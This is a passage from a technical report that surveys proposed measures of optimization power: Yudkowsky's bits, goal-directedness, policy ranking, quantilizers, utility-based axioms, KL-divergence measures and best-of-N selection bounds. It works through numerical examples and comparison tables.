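It is often unclear what counts as doing nothing. For someone driving on a winding road, it could mean holding the wheel still or letting go of it. Either way the car soon ends up in a ditch, so an ordinary driver would score many bits just by getting home. The formula also fails when the result of inaction is certain. If $1,000 left in a safe always stays $1,000, the baseline probability of having any more is zero, so a gain of one dollar scores infinitely many bits, the same as a gain of a million.

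### Acting at random

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. If the baseline policy picks among the available actions at random, nobody has to decide which action counts as doing nothing.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use this baseline to measure how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. The researchers construct a range of model mice, from one that never gets the cheese, through one that moves at random, to one that always gets it. Each model behaves as randomly as its success rate allows. They then find the model that best predicts the real mouse and calculate how much better it predicts than the random model does. For a single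 decision with k possible actions, the measure is

max over models m of E[ln m(action | observation)] − ln(1/k),

where E is the average over what the real mouse does.

Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 percent, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50. The random model's average is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, whereas Yudkowsky's formula would give it an average of half a bit, because it gets the cheese half the time.

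A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The researchers accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, though they mention that the score could be made negative. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. For example, someone who wants sunshine and gets it scores zero, however rare sunshine is.

The highest possible score for one decision is the logarithm of the number of actions, and the limits for separate decisions add up. MacDermott and colleagues consider this natural, since a larger problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. But it means that padding the list of actions can still raise the score. If the mouse has 1,024 possible movements and only one leads to the cheese, a perfect mouse scores 10 bits, rather than the 1 bit it would score with two possible movements. The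 score thus depends on whether the observer counts an ear twitch as a separate action.

### A weaker optimizer

An engineer may care more about beating last year's machine than about beating chance. The baseline can then be the older machine's results. If an old program for designing aircraft wings produces a design at least as good as the new program's in one attempt out of eight, the new program scores 3 bits.

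If the weaker optimizer draws N options from the original baseline and keeps the best, using it as the new baseline lowers the score of very rare outcomes by about log₂ N bits. With N = 1,024, an outcome that scored 20 bits against the original baseline scores 10 bits against the weaker optimizer. An outcome that originally scored 10 bits now scores 0.66 bits, because the weaker optimizer does at least as well 63 percent of the time.

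One proposal is to describe a strong optimizer by a series of such comparisons, scoring each system against the next simpler one. Each step could be small enough to measure, even if no one could measure the whole distance from a blind shuffle. But the steps don't generally add up. Suppose machine A produces each of the eight states equally often, machine B produces X6 half the time and X7 half the time, and machine C always produces X7. B averages 2.5 bits against A and C scores 1 bit against B, for a total of 3.5 bits, but C scores only 3 bits when compared directly with A. Also, if the weaker machine always gets stuck at the same result, any better result scores infinitely many bits.

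### Ranking policies instead of outcomes

The scores so far mostly depend on what a system happened to achieve. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposes ranking whole policies by how well they do on average. Take an agent with policy π\* and utility function U, and draw other policies π at random from a distribution ξ. The score is

g = −log₂ Pr[E(U | π) ≥ E(U | π\*)],

which is minus the logarithm of the fraction of policies that do at least as well in expectation.

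The mouse has four fixed policies: go toward the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. If they have equal weight, going toward the cheese scores 2 bits, because it is the best of the four. Always going left scores 0.4 bits, because it works half the time and three of the four policies do at least that well. But with equal weights, adding policies can inflate the score here too. If the cheese could be in any of twenty places and the mouse can tell them apart, there are 2²⁰ ways to assign a left or right turn to each place. Only one is perfect, so going toward the cheese now scores 20 bits, even though the mouse's behavior hasn't changed.

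Kosoy therefore gives simpler policies more weight. If the shortest program for a policy is K bits long, its weight is roughly 2⁻ᴷ. "Go toward the cheese" is a short program whether there are two places or twenty, so the score stays low. The score of Armstrong's agent also stays low, because "print 0" is equally short for both printers. In general, an agent can't score much more than the length of the shortest program that does as well.

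Ranking policies instead of outcomes removes several difficulties. The roulette player who wins on one number out of 37 no longer gets 5.2 bits, because betting on any other number is just as good on average. We don't have to match worlds with the agent to worlds without it, because the agent's body is present whichever policy it follows. The foolish king also loses much of his advantage over the brilliant peasant, because ordering a palace is a simple policy for a king and so scores few bits.

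Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses a similar idea in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. He compares a system with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions in a baseline. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth, which is roughly like drawing ten actions and keeping the best. A system's score is −log₂ q, where q is the value at which the quantilizer does as well as the system on average. Hubinger defines q as the smallest value at which the quantilizer does at least as well, and he notes that this can be undefined if all the top actions are equally good. The largest such value is a better choice, because lowering q never makes a quantilizer do worse.

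The next table, calculated for this report, applies these methods to the eight states. It assumes utilities from 0 to 7 and gives equal weight to eight policies, each of which always produces one state.

| What the machine produces | Average bits of its outcomes | Bits from ranking policies | Bits from the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always X6 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| X7 or X4, half the time each | 2 | 2 | 1 |
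| A random state each time | 1.09 | 1 | 0 |

Only the quantilizer gives an idle process zero bits. It also scores the unreliable machine below a guaranteed X6, which is correct for these utilities because the machine averages 5.5.

Hubinger wanted to use the measure to compare goals. He worried that a training method might produce AI systems that are much better at pursuing some of a person's goals than others. His example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wants the company to make money but presumably also wants the world to be in a good state. If his AI is much better at making money, he may make less progress on his other goals. Hubinger proposed measuring how many bits a training method achieves for each goal and checking that the number doesn't vary much between goals. Kosoy responded that the comparison should correct for how complicated each goal is to describe. A system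 that works equally well for every goal may have to contain a description of its goal, which would make its program longer when the goal is complicated.

The weights depend on the programming language. If a language has a single short instruction for "play like the world chess champion", playing like the champion scores almost nothing. Kosoy points out that switching languages can change her measure by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant matters little for policies that take millions of bits to describe. But if the translator is 1,000 bits long, a policy that scores 50 bits in one language could have a very different score in the other. A commenter on Hubinger's post noticed that a policy can count as simple even if it fills trillions of pages. If someone in a very simple universe writes the policy down in a prominent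 place, a short program can describe the universe and point to that place.

Program length also leaves out running time. A short program can play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, although no real computer could finish running it. Its existence limits the score of every chess player, however good. In *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy calls the version without limits on computation a toy model and says a more realistic one would account for the computing resources used.

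### Convergence without a baseline

Alex Flint, another researcher in agent foundations, defines optimization without any baseline. He says an optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. A marble in a bowl is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns if someone nudges it, but a marble on a flat table is not, because it stays wherever the nudge leaves it.

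Flint applies the definition to a whole system, such as a builder together with the building site, so it doesn't require drawing a boundary around an agent or imagining the world without it. This avoids both Armstrong's objection and Demski's. An observer can also test convergence directly by starting the system in different states and disturbing it.

The observer still has to decide which starting states and disturbances count. A program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting a guess will recover if someone changes the guess, but not if someone scrambles its code. Flint's definition also doesn't measure how strongly a system optimizes. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested measuring this by the logarithm of the percentile of outcomes that the system tends to reach. But a percentile requires a probability distribution over outcomes, so this measure again requires choosing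 a baseline.

### The bottle cap

The bottle cap example in the first section comes from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, who used it to criticize definitions based only on whether something makes a goal more likely to be achieved. A good measure should assign the cap little or no optimization power for keeping water in the bottle. The table shows the results for half a litre of water on a bumpy car journey, using some assumed figures.

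| Method | Result for the bottle cap |
|---|---|
| Equal weight on every position of the water | More than 10²⁶ bits, if each molecule could independently be anywhere in a room of 50 cubic metres |
| Cap removed | 10 bits, if the water would stay in on one journey in about 1,000 |
| Cap does nothing | 0 bits, because the cap is already doing nothing |
| Cap acts at random | 0 bits, because there is only one thing it can do |
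| Weaker cap | 1 bit, if the weaker cap leaks on half of the journeys |
| Ranking of the cap's policies | 0 bits, because it has only one policy |
| Flint's convergence | Not an optimizing system, because spilled water doesn't return to the bottle |

The methods that give the cap zero bits compare its behaviour either with its own inaction or with other things it could do. A thermostat that turns a heater on when a room is cold has two possible actions at each reading, so it can score up to 1 bit per reading against a random policy. It seems right that the thermostat can score higher than the cap, since it responds to the temperature and the cap doesn't respond to anything.

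Someone has to decide what the system could have done. If an observer describes a bottle cap as having two possible actions, sealing the bottle and leaving it open, the cap always takes the better one and scores 1 bit by the formula of MacDermott and colleagues. We can reasonably object that the cap can't choose between them, but we know this from how caps work, and the formula doesn't include that knowledge.

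Hubinger's definition of an optimizer needs no baseline. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, he said that a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. A bottle cap does no such search, so it isn't an optimizer, however improbable the position of the water. But this definition doesn't measure optimization in bits, and nobody can apply it by looking at the outcome alone.

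## Measures that count how much better the outcome is

In the eight-state example, Yudkowsky's formula gives an average of 2 bits both to a machine that always produces X6 and to an unreliable one that produces X7 half the time and X4 the other half. With utilities from 0 to 7, the reliable machine is only slightly better on average, but Armstrong showed that the difference can be much larger.

If the utility of X7 rises to ten trillion and nothing else changes, X7 is still the best of eight states, so it still scores 3 bits, and both machines still score 2. But the unreliable machine now averages about five trillion units of utility, while the reliable one still gets 6. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, the scores again stay the same, but the reliable machine is now better by almost five trillion.

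Suppose an optimizer achieves the second-best of three outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that this should count for more if the outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same number of bits in both cases.

Several people have therefore looked for a measure that uses utilities. This is difficult because the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, and a good measure shouldn't depend on them.

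### Growth in expected utility

In 2012 Alex Altair tried to define optimization power at a single moment, using the rate at which expected utility (EU) changes. He wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, because he thought optimizers naturally improve themselves and get better and better returns. After rejecting several formulas, he tentatively proposed

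(dEU/dt) / |EU|,

which is the growth of expected utility as a fraction of its current size. The absolute value keeps the sign right when expected utility is negative. Altair thought it looked ad hoc, and he noticed that the formula breaks down when expected utility is zero.

Suppose expected utility is 2 and rises by 1 a year. The measure is then 0.5. If we multiply all the utilities by 10, expected utility is 20 and rises by 10 a year, so the measure is still 0.5. But if we add 100 to the original utilities, expected utility is 102 and rises by 1 a year, so the measure is about 0.01. The preferences and the events are the same in all three cases.

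In defence, Altair argued that utility may have a natural zero. Nobody would say that stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. He suggested that zero is the point at which an optimizer has no resources, since it then can't do anything. But an agent that ends up with no resources may still have brought about the outcome it most wanted, as when a soldier dies to save a city.

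One commenter saw no reason to require exponential growth and preferred to use only the rate of change of expected utility. Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't affect that rate, but multiplying them by 10 makes it ten times larger.

### Shares of the baseline's utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the baseline probability in Yudkowsky's formula with a share of the baseline's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome w so that the choice of zero doesn't matter. For an outcome x and a baseline p, the score is

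One measure of the optimization power behind an outcome x is −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes ].

In the eight-state example with utilities from 0 to 7, the utilities add up to 28. X7 accounts for 7 of the 28, or a quarter, so it scores 2 bits. X6 and X7 together account for 13, so X6 scores 1.11 bits. X4 scores 0.35 bits. The machine that produces X7 or X4 therefore averages 1.17 bits, slightly more than the machine that always produces X6. The formula uses utilities but still ranks these machines wrongly, since the first has the lower average utility.

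It is also sensitive to outcomes that never happen. Add a ninth state with a utility of −1,000 and a baseline probability of zero. Measured from this new worst state, the original eight have almost equal utilities, from 1,000 to 1,007. X7 now scores 2.995 bits, X6 scores 1.996 and X4 scores 0.997, which are nearly Yudkowsky's 3, 2 and 1. One imaginary disaster has removed almost all the information about utility differences. (*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the damage differently, claiming that such a disaster can push the score as low as one likes, but its own formula takes the score back to Yudkowsky's.)

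A commenter proposed measuring utility from what would happen by default instead of from the worst outcome. This doesn't work in the same formula, because it would mean dividing by the default's average gain over itself, which is zero.

### Utility as the length of a description

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, shows how to express any utility function in bits. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states and long ones to improbable states. A state with probability P takes −log₂ P bits. If a code is designed for a world that probably contains a house, a pile of lumber takes a long description, and a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

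To turn a utility function into such a code, we give each state x the probability

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u over all the states. The description of x is then log₂ Z − u(x) bits long. Since Z is fixed, making the average description shorter is the same as making the average utility higher. With utilities from 0 to 7, Z is 255, so X7 takes 0.99 bits, X6 takes 1.99 and X0 takes 7.99. Moving the world from X0 to X7 saves 7 bits.

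The savings are just differences in utility, so if we multiply the utilities by 10, the same move saves 70 bits. Wentworth points out that every utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for each positive number we could multiply the utilities by. These codes all lead to the same choices, but they assign different numbers of bits.

In the discussion of his post, Wentworth nevertheless argued that compression gives a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small. A commenter had imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and a person who likes three-quarters of them. Restricting the world to those states shortens its description from 100 bits to 99.58, and the commenter thought this saving was too small to reflect how much the person might care. Wentworth replied that the small number was correct, because the target is large and easy to hit, and hitting it would require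 other agents to give up very little. But the saving of 0.42 bits comes from counting states, as in Yudkowsky's formula. In the code built from utilities, moving from a disliked state to a liked one could save 1 bit or 1,000, depending on how we scale the utilities.

Utilities with no upper limit are also a problem. If someone always wants one more paperclip, 2^u grows forever, so the sum Z is infinite and the probabilities can't add up to 1. Wentworth solves this by tracking only how many more bits one state needs than another. This works for comparing states, but again leaves the scale undetermined.

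We could base the scale on how a system behaves. One commenter suspected that real systems don't always take the best option, but take better options more often. If a system chooses the better of two options 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, which we could treat as a difference of 2 bits. The scale would then reflect how reliably the system chooses as well as its preferences. For a system that never makes a mistake, any two options would differ by infinitely many bits unless the system was indifferent between them.

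### Six requirements

In August 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel stopped testing formulas one at a time and wrote down what a measure should do. They considered a finite set of outcomes, a baseline p, a utility function u and an action a that leads to a distribution pₐ over the outcomes. E(u | p) is the average utility under the baseline, and E(u | pₐ) is the average utility under the action. They wanted a number OP(p, pₐ, u) that meets six requirements:

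1. Continuity: small changes in p, pₐ or u don't make the score jump.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if E(u | pₐ) = E(u | p), the score is 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: if one action has a higher expected utility than another, it has a higher score.
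6. Convex-linearity: if someone takes action a with probability λ and action b otherwise, the score is λ times the score of a plus (1 − λ) times the score of b.

They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to get from expected utility alone, as entropy does for probability.

The first five requirements need an exception that the two researchers don't mention. Suppose we multiply a utility function by smaller and smaller positive numbers, so that every utility approaches zero. By requirement 2, the score never changes. But an agent whose utilities are all zero is indifferent between all outcomes, so by requirement 4 all its actions score 0. By continuity, the original score must also have been 0, which contradicts requirement 5. Excluding agents who are indifferent between all outcomes avoids this contradiction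 and loses little, since they have nothing to optimize.

With that exception, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 1 shows that the requirements leave little freedom in choosing a measure. The proof begins with convex-linearity. Any distribution over outcomes is a mixture of distributions that each make one outcome certain, so the score of an action must be an average of the scores v(x) of individual outcomes x. By requirements 2 and 3, v depends on the agent's preferences and the baseline, but not on which of the equivalent utility functions we use to describe those preferences.

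Strict monotonicity then means that averages of v rank gambles in the same order as averages of u. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, v can then differ from u only by a shift and a positive rescaling, so it is itself a utility function for the same agent. Requirement 4 fixes the shift, because the baseline has to score 0. This leaves

OP = [E(u | pₐ) − E(u | p)] / s,

where s is a positive unit that doubles whenever we double the utilities. Conversely, any such formula meets all six requirements as long as s varies continuously. The measure is therefore the gain in expected utility, and the only remaining choice is the unit.

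One possible unit is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested using the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which measures how widely utilities are spread around their average. For the eight states this is 2.29. Always producing X7 scores 1.53 standard deviations, always producing X6 scores 1.09, and the machine that produces X7 or X4 scores 0.87. If X7 has a utility of ten trillion, the machine that produces X7 or X4 scores 1.13 and the one that always produces X6 scores −0.38, because a random draw now has a higher average utility than X6. This method handles Armstrong's examples correctly, but its results aren't in bits. The same commenter recommended giving up bits for any measure based on utilities.

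### What the proposition leaves open

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe the result as negative evidence, not as proof that no useful measure exists. A unit that depended subtly on the baseline and the preferences might still be interesting. It would affect comparisons between baselines or between agents with different goals, but not how one agent's actions rank against a given baseline. For instance, a commenter imagined two identical machines, one given an easy task and the other an impossible one. Whether they should get the same score depends on whether we want to measure their ability or their success.

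The two researchers thought the most promising next step was to consider a series of actions. A natural requirement is that if one action takes the world from distribution 1 to distribution 2, and another takes it from 2 to 3, their scores add up to the score for going straight from 1 to 3. Together with Proposition 1, this means the unit can't depend on the baseline, because the gain from 2 to 3 has to count the same whether we use the unit for baseline 1 or baseline 2. This rules out the standard deviation as a unit. The difference between the best and worst outcomes is still allowed, but then an imaginary disaster can again shrink every score.

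One can also reject some of the requirements. A commenter compared getting a menial job with getting away with robbing someone at gunpoint, where the goal is to maximize income. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery may be much harder. MacDermott replied that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. Being able to rob people isn't very impressive if you neither enjoy it nor make much money from it. This is reasonable for a measure of how well agents serve their own goals, but a measure of difficulty should drop requirement 5.

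Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's possible outcomes, meets requirements 2, 3 and 6 but fails the other three. It isn't continuous, because the score jumps when two states tie. If we gradually raise X5's utility from 5 to 6, an action certain to produce X6 scores 2 bits until the two states tie, and 1.415 bits once they do. The measure fails requirement 4 because an idle process usually scores above zero.

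MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that the measure also fails strict monotonicity, using an example with three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. Another action produces the worst outcome half the time and the best half the time, so its expected utility is 2. The worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so this action averages 0.79 bits, which is more than the first action scores despite its lower expected utility.

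Yudkowsky's measure does even worse when the actions are compared with doing nothing. The baseline's average utility is 2.33, so the action with an expected utility of 3 improves on it and the action with an expected utility of 2 makes things worse. But the measure gives doing nothing an average of 0.72 bits, and it scores the helpful action below that and the harmful one above it.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a small repair: calculate the action's expected utility first, then ask how often the baseline does at least that well. If utilities under the baseline follow a bell curve and an action raises expected utility by one standard deviation, the probability is about 0.16 and the score is 2.65 bits. Another commenter objected that this is the same as Yudkowsky's definition, and the proposer agreed. The two measures do coincide when an action's outcome is certain,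 but not when it is a gamble. If X7 has a utility of ten trillion, only X7 can match the expected utility of an even chance of X7 or X4, so the gamble scores 3 bits and correctly beats a certain X6. But the repaired measure still misses large differences in utility. If X6 has a utility of ten trillion minus one, the gamble and the certain X6 tie at 2 bits, although X6 is far better.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

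Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five requirements. It starts with disturbance, which is how much an action changes the world, for better or worse. An action's amount of optimization is the least disturbance that could achieve at least the same expected utility. If an action changes a great deal but a much smaller change would have done as well, only the smaller change counts.

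MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by KL divergence and write the score for an improvement as

min D(p ‖ p′) over all distributions p′ with E(u | p′) ≥ E(u | pₐ),

where D(P ‖ Q) is the average, under P, of log₂(P/Q). This order causes trouble when success is certain. If an action always produces X7, then the only p′ that does as well also produces X7 every time. The baseline gives each of the other seven states a probability of 1/8, whereas p′ gives them 0. The average therefore includes the logarithm of 1/8 divided by zero, and the score is infinite.

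If we reverse the order and minimize D(p′ ‖ p), we take the average under p′ instead. Since p′ puts all its probability on X7, the score is log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's. In general, when the best outcome is certain, the reversed formula gives a score of −log₂ of that outcome's baseline probability.

The two versions differ when success is nearly certain, as in MacDermott's example of a tidying robot. Without the robot, the room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048.

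| How often the robot tidies the room | Bits, formula as printed | Bits, divergence reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 99.9999% | 19.9 | 11.0 |
| Always | Infinite | 11 |

The printed formula mainly reflects how rarely the robot fails, so its score keeps rising as the last failures disappear, while the reversed version levels off at 11 bits. A disadvantage of the reversed version is that its score is infinite whenever an action can produce an outcome that the baseline rules out. For example, if $1,000 in a safe always stays $1,000, an action that makes $1,000 and $2,000 equally likely scores infinitely many bits in the reversed version but only 1 bit in the printed one.

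For a loss of expected utility, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the least disturbance needed to get from the action's result back to something as good as the baseline:

min D(pₐ ‖ p′) over all distributions p′ with E(u | p′) ≥ E(u | p).

The result already comes first here, so reversing the formula for improvements also makes the two halves consistent. The two researchers intend this to cover accidental damage. For deliberate sabotage, they suggest measuring the smallest disturbance needed to produce an even worse outcome.

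Assuming utilities from 0 to 7, the reversed formula gives a machine that always produces X6 a score of 1.01 bits, instead of Yudkowsky's 2. Forcing the world into X6 every time takes a disturbance of 3 bits, the same as forcing it into X7. But a distribution can also reach an average utility of 6 by making X7 the most likely state and each lower state about half as likely as the one above it, which takes only 1.01 bits. The machine that produces X7 or X4 scores 0.60 bits, so it correctly ranks lower. When X7 has a utility of ten trillion, the machine that produces X7 or X4 still scores 0.60 bits, but the one that always produces X6 drops to −0.19.

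The next table compares the measures on the case with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4.

| Measure | Middle outcome every time | Worst or best, half the time each | Idle process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Share of utility above the worst, in bits | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviations above the baseline | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0 |
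| Garrabrant's bits, reversed for improvements | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0 |

Garrabrant's measure ranks the actions correctly and still uses bits, but it no longer gives individual outcomes scores that we can average. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. Always getting the better one scores 1 bit, and leaving things alone scores 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these two actions produces the better outcome three times in four, but it scores 0.19 bits rather than 0.5, the average of the two actions' scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without the information content of individual events. How much this matters depends on how closely one wants optimization to resemble information.

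### Orderings or utilities

Altair built his 2012 measure on utility, but later decided that optimization has nothing to do with utility. In his *Draft introduction to optimization*, he defines an optimizing system as one whose state moves up an ordering over time, and he says that the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". To measure the movement, he adds a probability distribution and uses Yudkowsky's bits, which don't depend on how much better one state is than another.

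Altair's reason is that utilities are for choosing between gambles, which only some optimizers do. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network step by step, each time calculating which small change would reduce the network's errors and making it. In natural selection, mutations arise at random, and some of the organisms that carry them die. Neither process involves deciding whether a 70 percent chance of one result is better than a 30 percent chance of another. Altair reserves the word "agent" for optimizers that have to make such choices.

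MacDermott wasn't convinced that this distinction requires leaving utilities out. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, we could use those frequencies to assign something like utilities to the holes. He admitted that it would be somewhat circular to derive utilities from the ball's behaviour and then use them to measure how well the ball optimizes. The question doesn't arise in Altair's examples because he uses only deterministic systems, where each starting state leads to exactly one path.

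*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, from the 2024 research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that an ordering isn't enough once chance is involved, because it can't rank gambles. For example, an ordering alone doesn't determine which of two agents does better if one achieves the best state half the time and the third-best half the time, while the other achieves the second-best state 99 percent of the time and the fourth-best 1 percent of the time.

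Comparing the two agents' average bits can favor the one with lower average utility. With eight equally likely states, the agent that sometimes reaches the best state averages 2.21 bits and the more consistent one averages 1.99. But if the four best states have utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the consistent agent averages 8.91 units of utility and the other only 5.5. Averaging bits treats them as utilities, but the baseline, rather than anyone's preferences, determines the size of each step. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* similarly points out that choosing the agent with the most expected bits turns optimization into maximizing a numerical reward.

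According to the same work, a difficulty arises even in systems without chance, because a system passes through many states and someone has to decide when to measure it. Averaging over time would require numerical values, whereas an ordering only lets us pick out states such as the best, worst or median along the way. Altair replied that he never combines states over time, because once we know how good the later state is, the earlier ones no longer matter. If an agent cares about having done something in the past, its memory of doing so can be part of the later state. This answers the objection about averaging, but we still have to choose when to measure the system.

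MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conceded that their search might be misguided. Altair might be right that optimization concerns only orderings, or utility functions might already be the measure they wanted, since expected utility directly measures how well an agent is doing. Altair replied that there are two separate concepts, and that maximizing a utility function is optimization with extra structure.

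The research group Dovetail makes a similar division in its wiki page *Optimization*. Any optimizing system can move up an ordering, and one can measure that movement in bits if there is a probability distribution over the system's states. The page lists expected utility as a further measure only for systems that contain an identifiable optimizer. This terminology is sensible, but it doesn't make bits a substitute for utilities when an optimizer takes risks.

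## Entropy, divergence and how far information limits steering

People measure optimization in bits in three ways. Yudkowsky measures the improbability of doing at least as well as the optimizer did. Others measure the fall in entropy, meaning how much more certain the result is with the optimizer than without it. Still others measure the KL divergence of the optimizer's results from the baseline.

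Improbability, entropy reduction and KL divergence sometimes give the same number. Suppose a seedling in good soil is equally likely to reach any of eight heights, from 0 (dead) to 7, and the gardener wants it tall. A treatment that always produces height 7 scores 3 bits for improbability. It also lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 0, and the KL divergence of the treated distribution from the untreated one is log₂(1 ÷ (1/8)) = 3 bits.

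If a frost kills the seedling, its height is again certain, so the entropy still falls by 3 bits and the divergence is still 3 bits. But the improbability score is 0, as it was for the switch that ended the world.

Improving the outcome can also raise entropy. In poor soil, the seedling dies 93 percent of the time and reaches each of the other seven heights 1 percent of the time. A fertilizer makes it reach height 6 or 7 with equal probability. The entropy rises from 0.56 bits to 1 bit, because death was almost certain without the fertilizer and the two heights are equally likely with it.

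| Case | Improbability (average bits) | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good soil, treatment always gives height 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Good soil, frost always kills | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor soil, fertilizer gives height 6 or 7 | 6.1 | −0.4 | 5.6 |

In good soil, the fall in entropy equals the KL divergence. This happens whenever the baseline gives all n outcomes the same probability, because both quantities are then log₂ n minus the entropy of the result. With any other baseline they can differ, and even have opposite signs.

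### The best of 1,024 draws

Best-of-N selection draws N options from the baseline and keeps the best. If N is 1,024 and the options' scores lie on a continuous scale, so there are no ties, the selection amounts to 10.8, 10 or 8.6 bits, depending on what we count.

Ten bits is log₂ 1,024, the number of bits needed to identify which of the 1,024 options we kept. This number depends only on how many options there were.

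The 10.8 bits are the average improbability of the result. For each option, let u be the baseline probability of one at least as good. As with an idle process, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and −ln u then follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The best option is the one with the largest −ln u. The same distribution describes the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random at a constant rate, so we can ask how long the last of 1,024 bulbs survives. The first failure comes after 1/1,024 of an average lifetime, the next after a further 1/1,023, and so on. The last bulb, once it is alone, survives for one more average lifetime. The expected total is

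1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,024 ≈ 7.51.

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the total is 10.83 bits. With a single draw, the sum is 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, which is also the average score of an idle process.

The average value of u for the best option is 1/1,025, which corresponds almost exactly to 10 bits. The average score is higher than 10 bits because the score is logarithmic, so the luckiest selections raise the average by more than the unlucky ones lower it.

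For the KL divergence, let v = 1 − u, the option's rank on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). All N draws rank at or below v with probability vᴺ, so the probability density of the best option's rank is N vᴺ⁻¹. The baseline density is 1 everywhere. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

E[ln(N vᴺ⁻¹)] = ln N + (N − 1) E[ln v] = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The last step holds because ln v averages −1/N for the best of N draws. For 1,024 draws, the result is 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits.

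This is less than 10 bits because, about 37 percent of the time, none of the 1,024 draws lands in the top 1/1,024 of the baseline. A process that always picked at random from the top 1/1,024 would have a divergence of exactly 10 bits and an average improbability of 11.44 bits.

| Number of draws | Improbability (average bits) | log₂ N | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
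| 2 | 2.16 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 10 | 8.56 |
| 60,000 | 16.71 | 15.87 | 14.43 |

The divergence depends heavily on the order of the distributions, as Garrabrant's measure did. Youssef Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives N − 1 − ln N nats for the divergence in the opposite direction. With 1,024 draws this is about 1,466 bits, because outcomes that are ordinary under the baseline are almost never selected.

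Machine-learning researchers long treated ln N − (N − 1)/N as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed 1 bit, because drawing more outputs can at most make the better one certain, but the formula gives 8.56 bits for 1,024 draws.

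The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the draws are unlikely to repeat one. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. With 1,024 draws and no output likelier than one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. Long passages of text can easily be that improbable, but one-word answers usually aren't. Beirami and colleagues therefore propose an estimate of the divergence that also uses the selected output's probability under the original model.

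### Divergence as a yardstick in training

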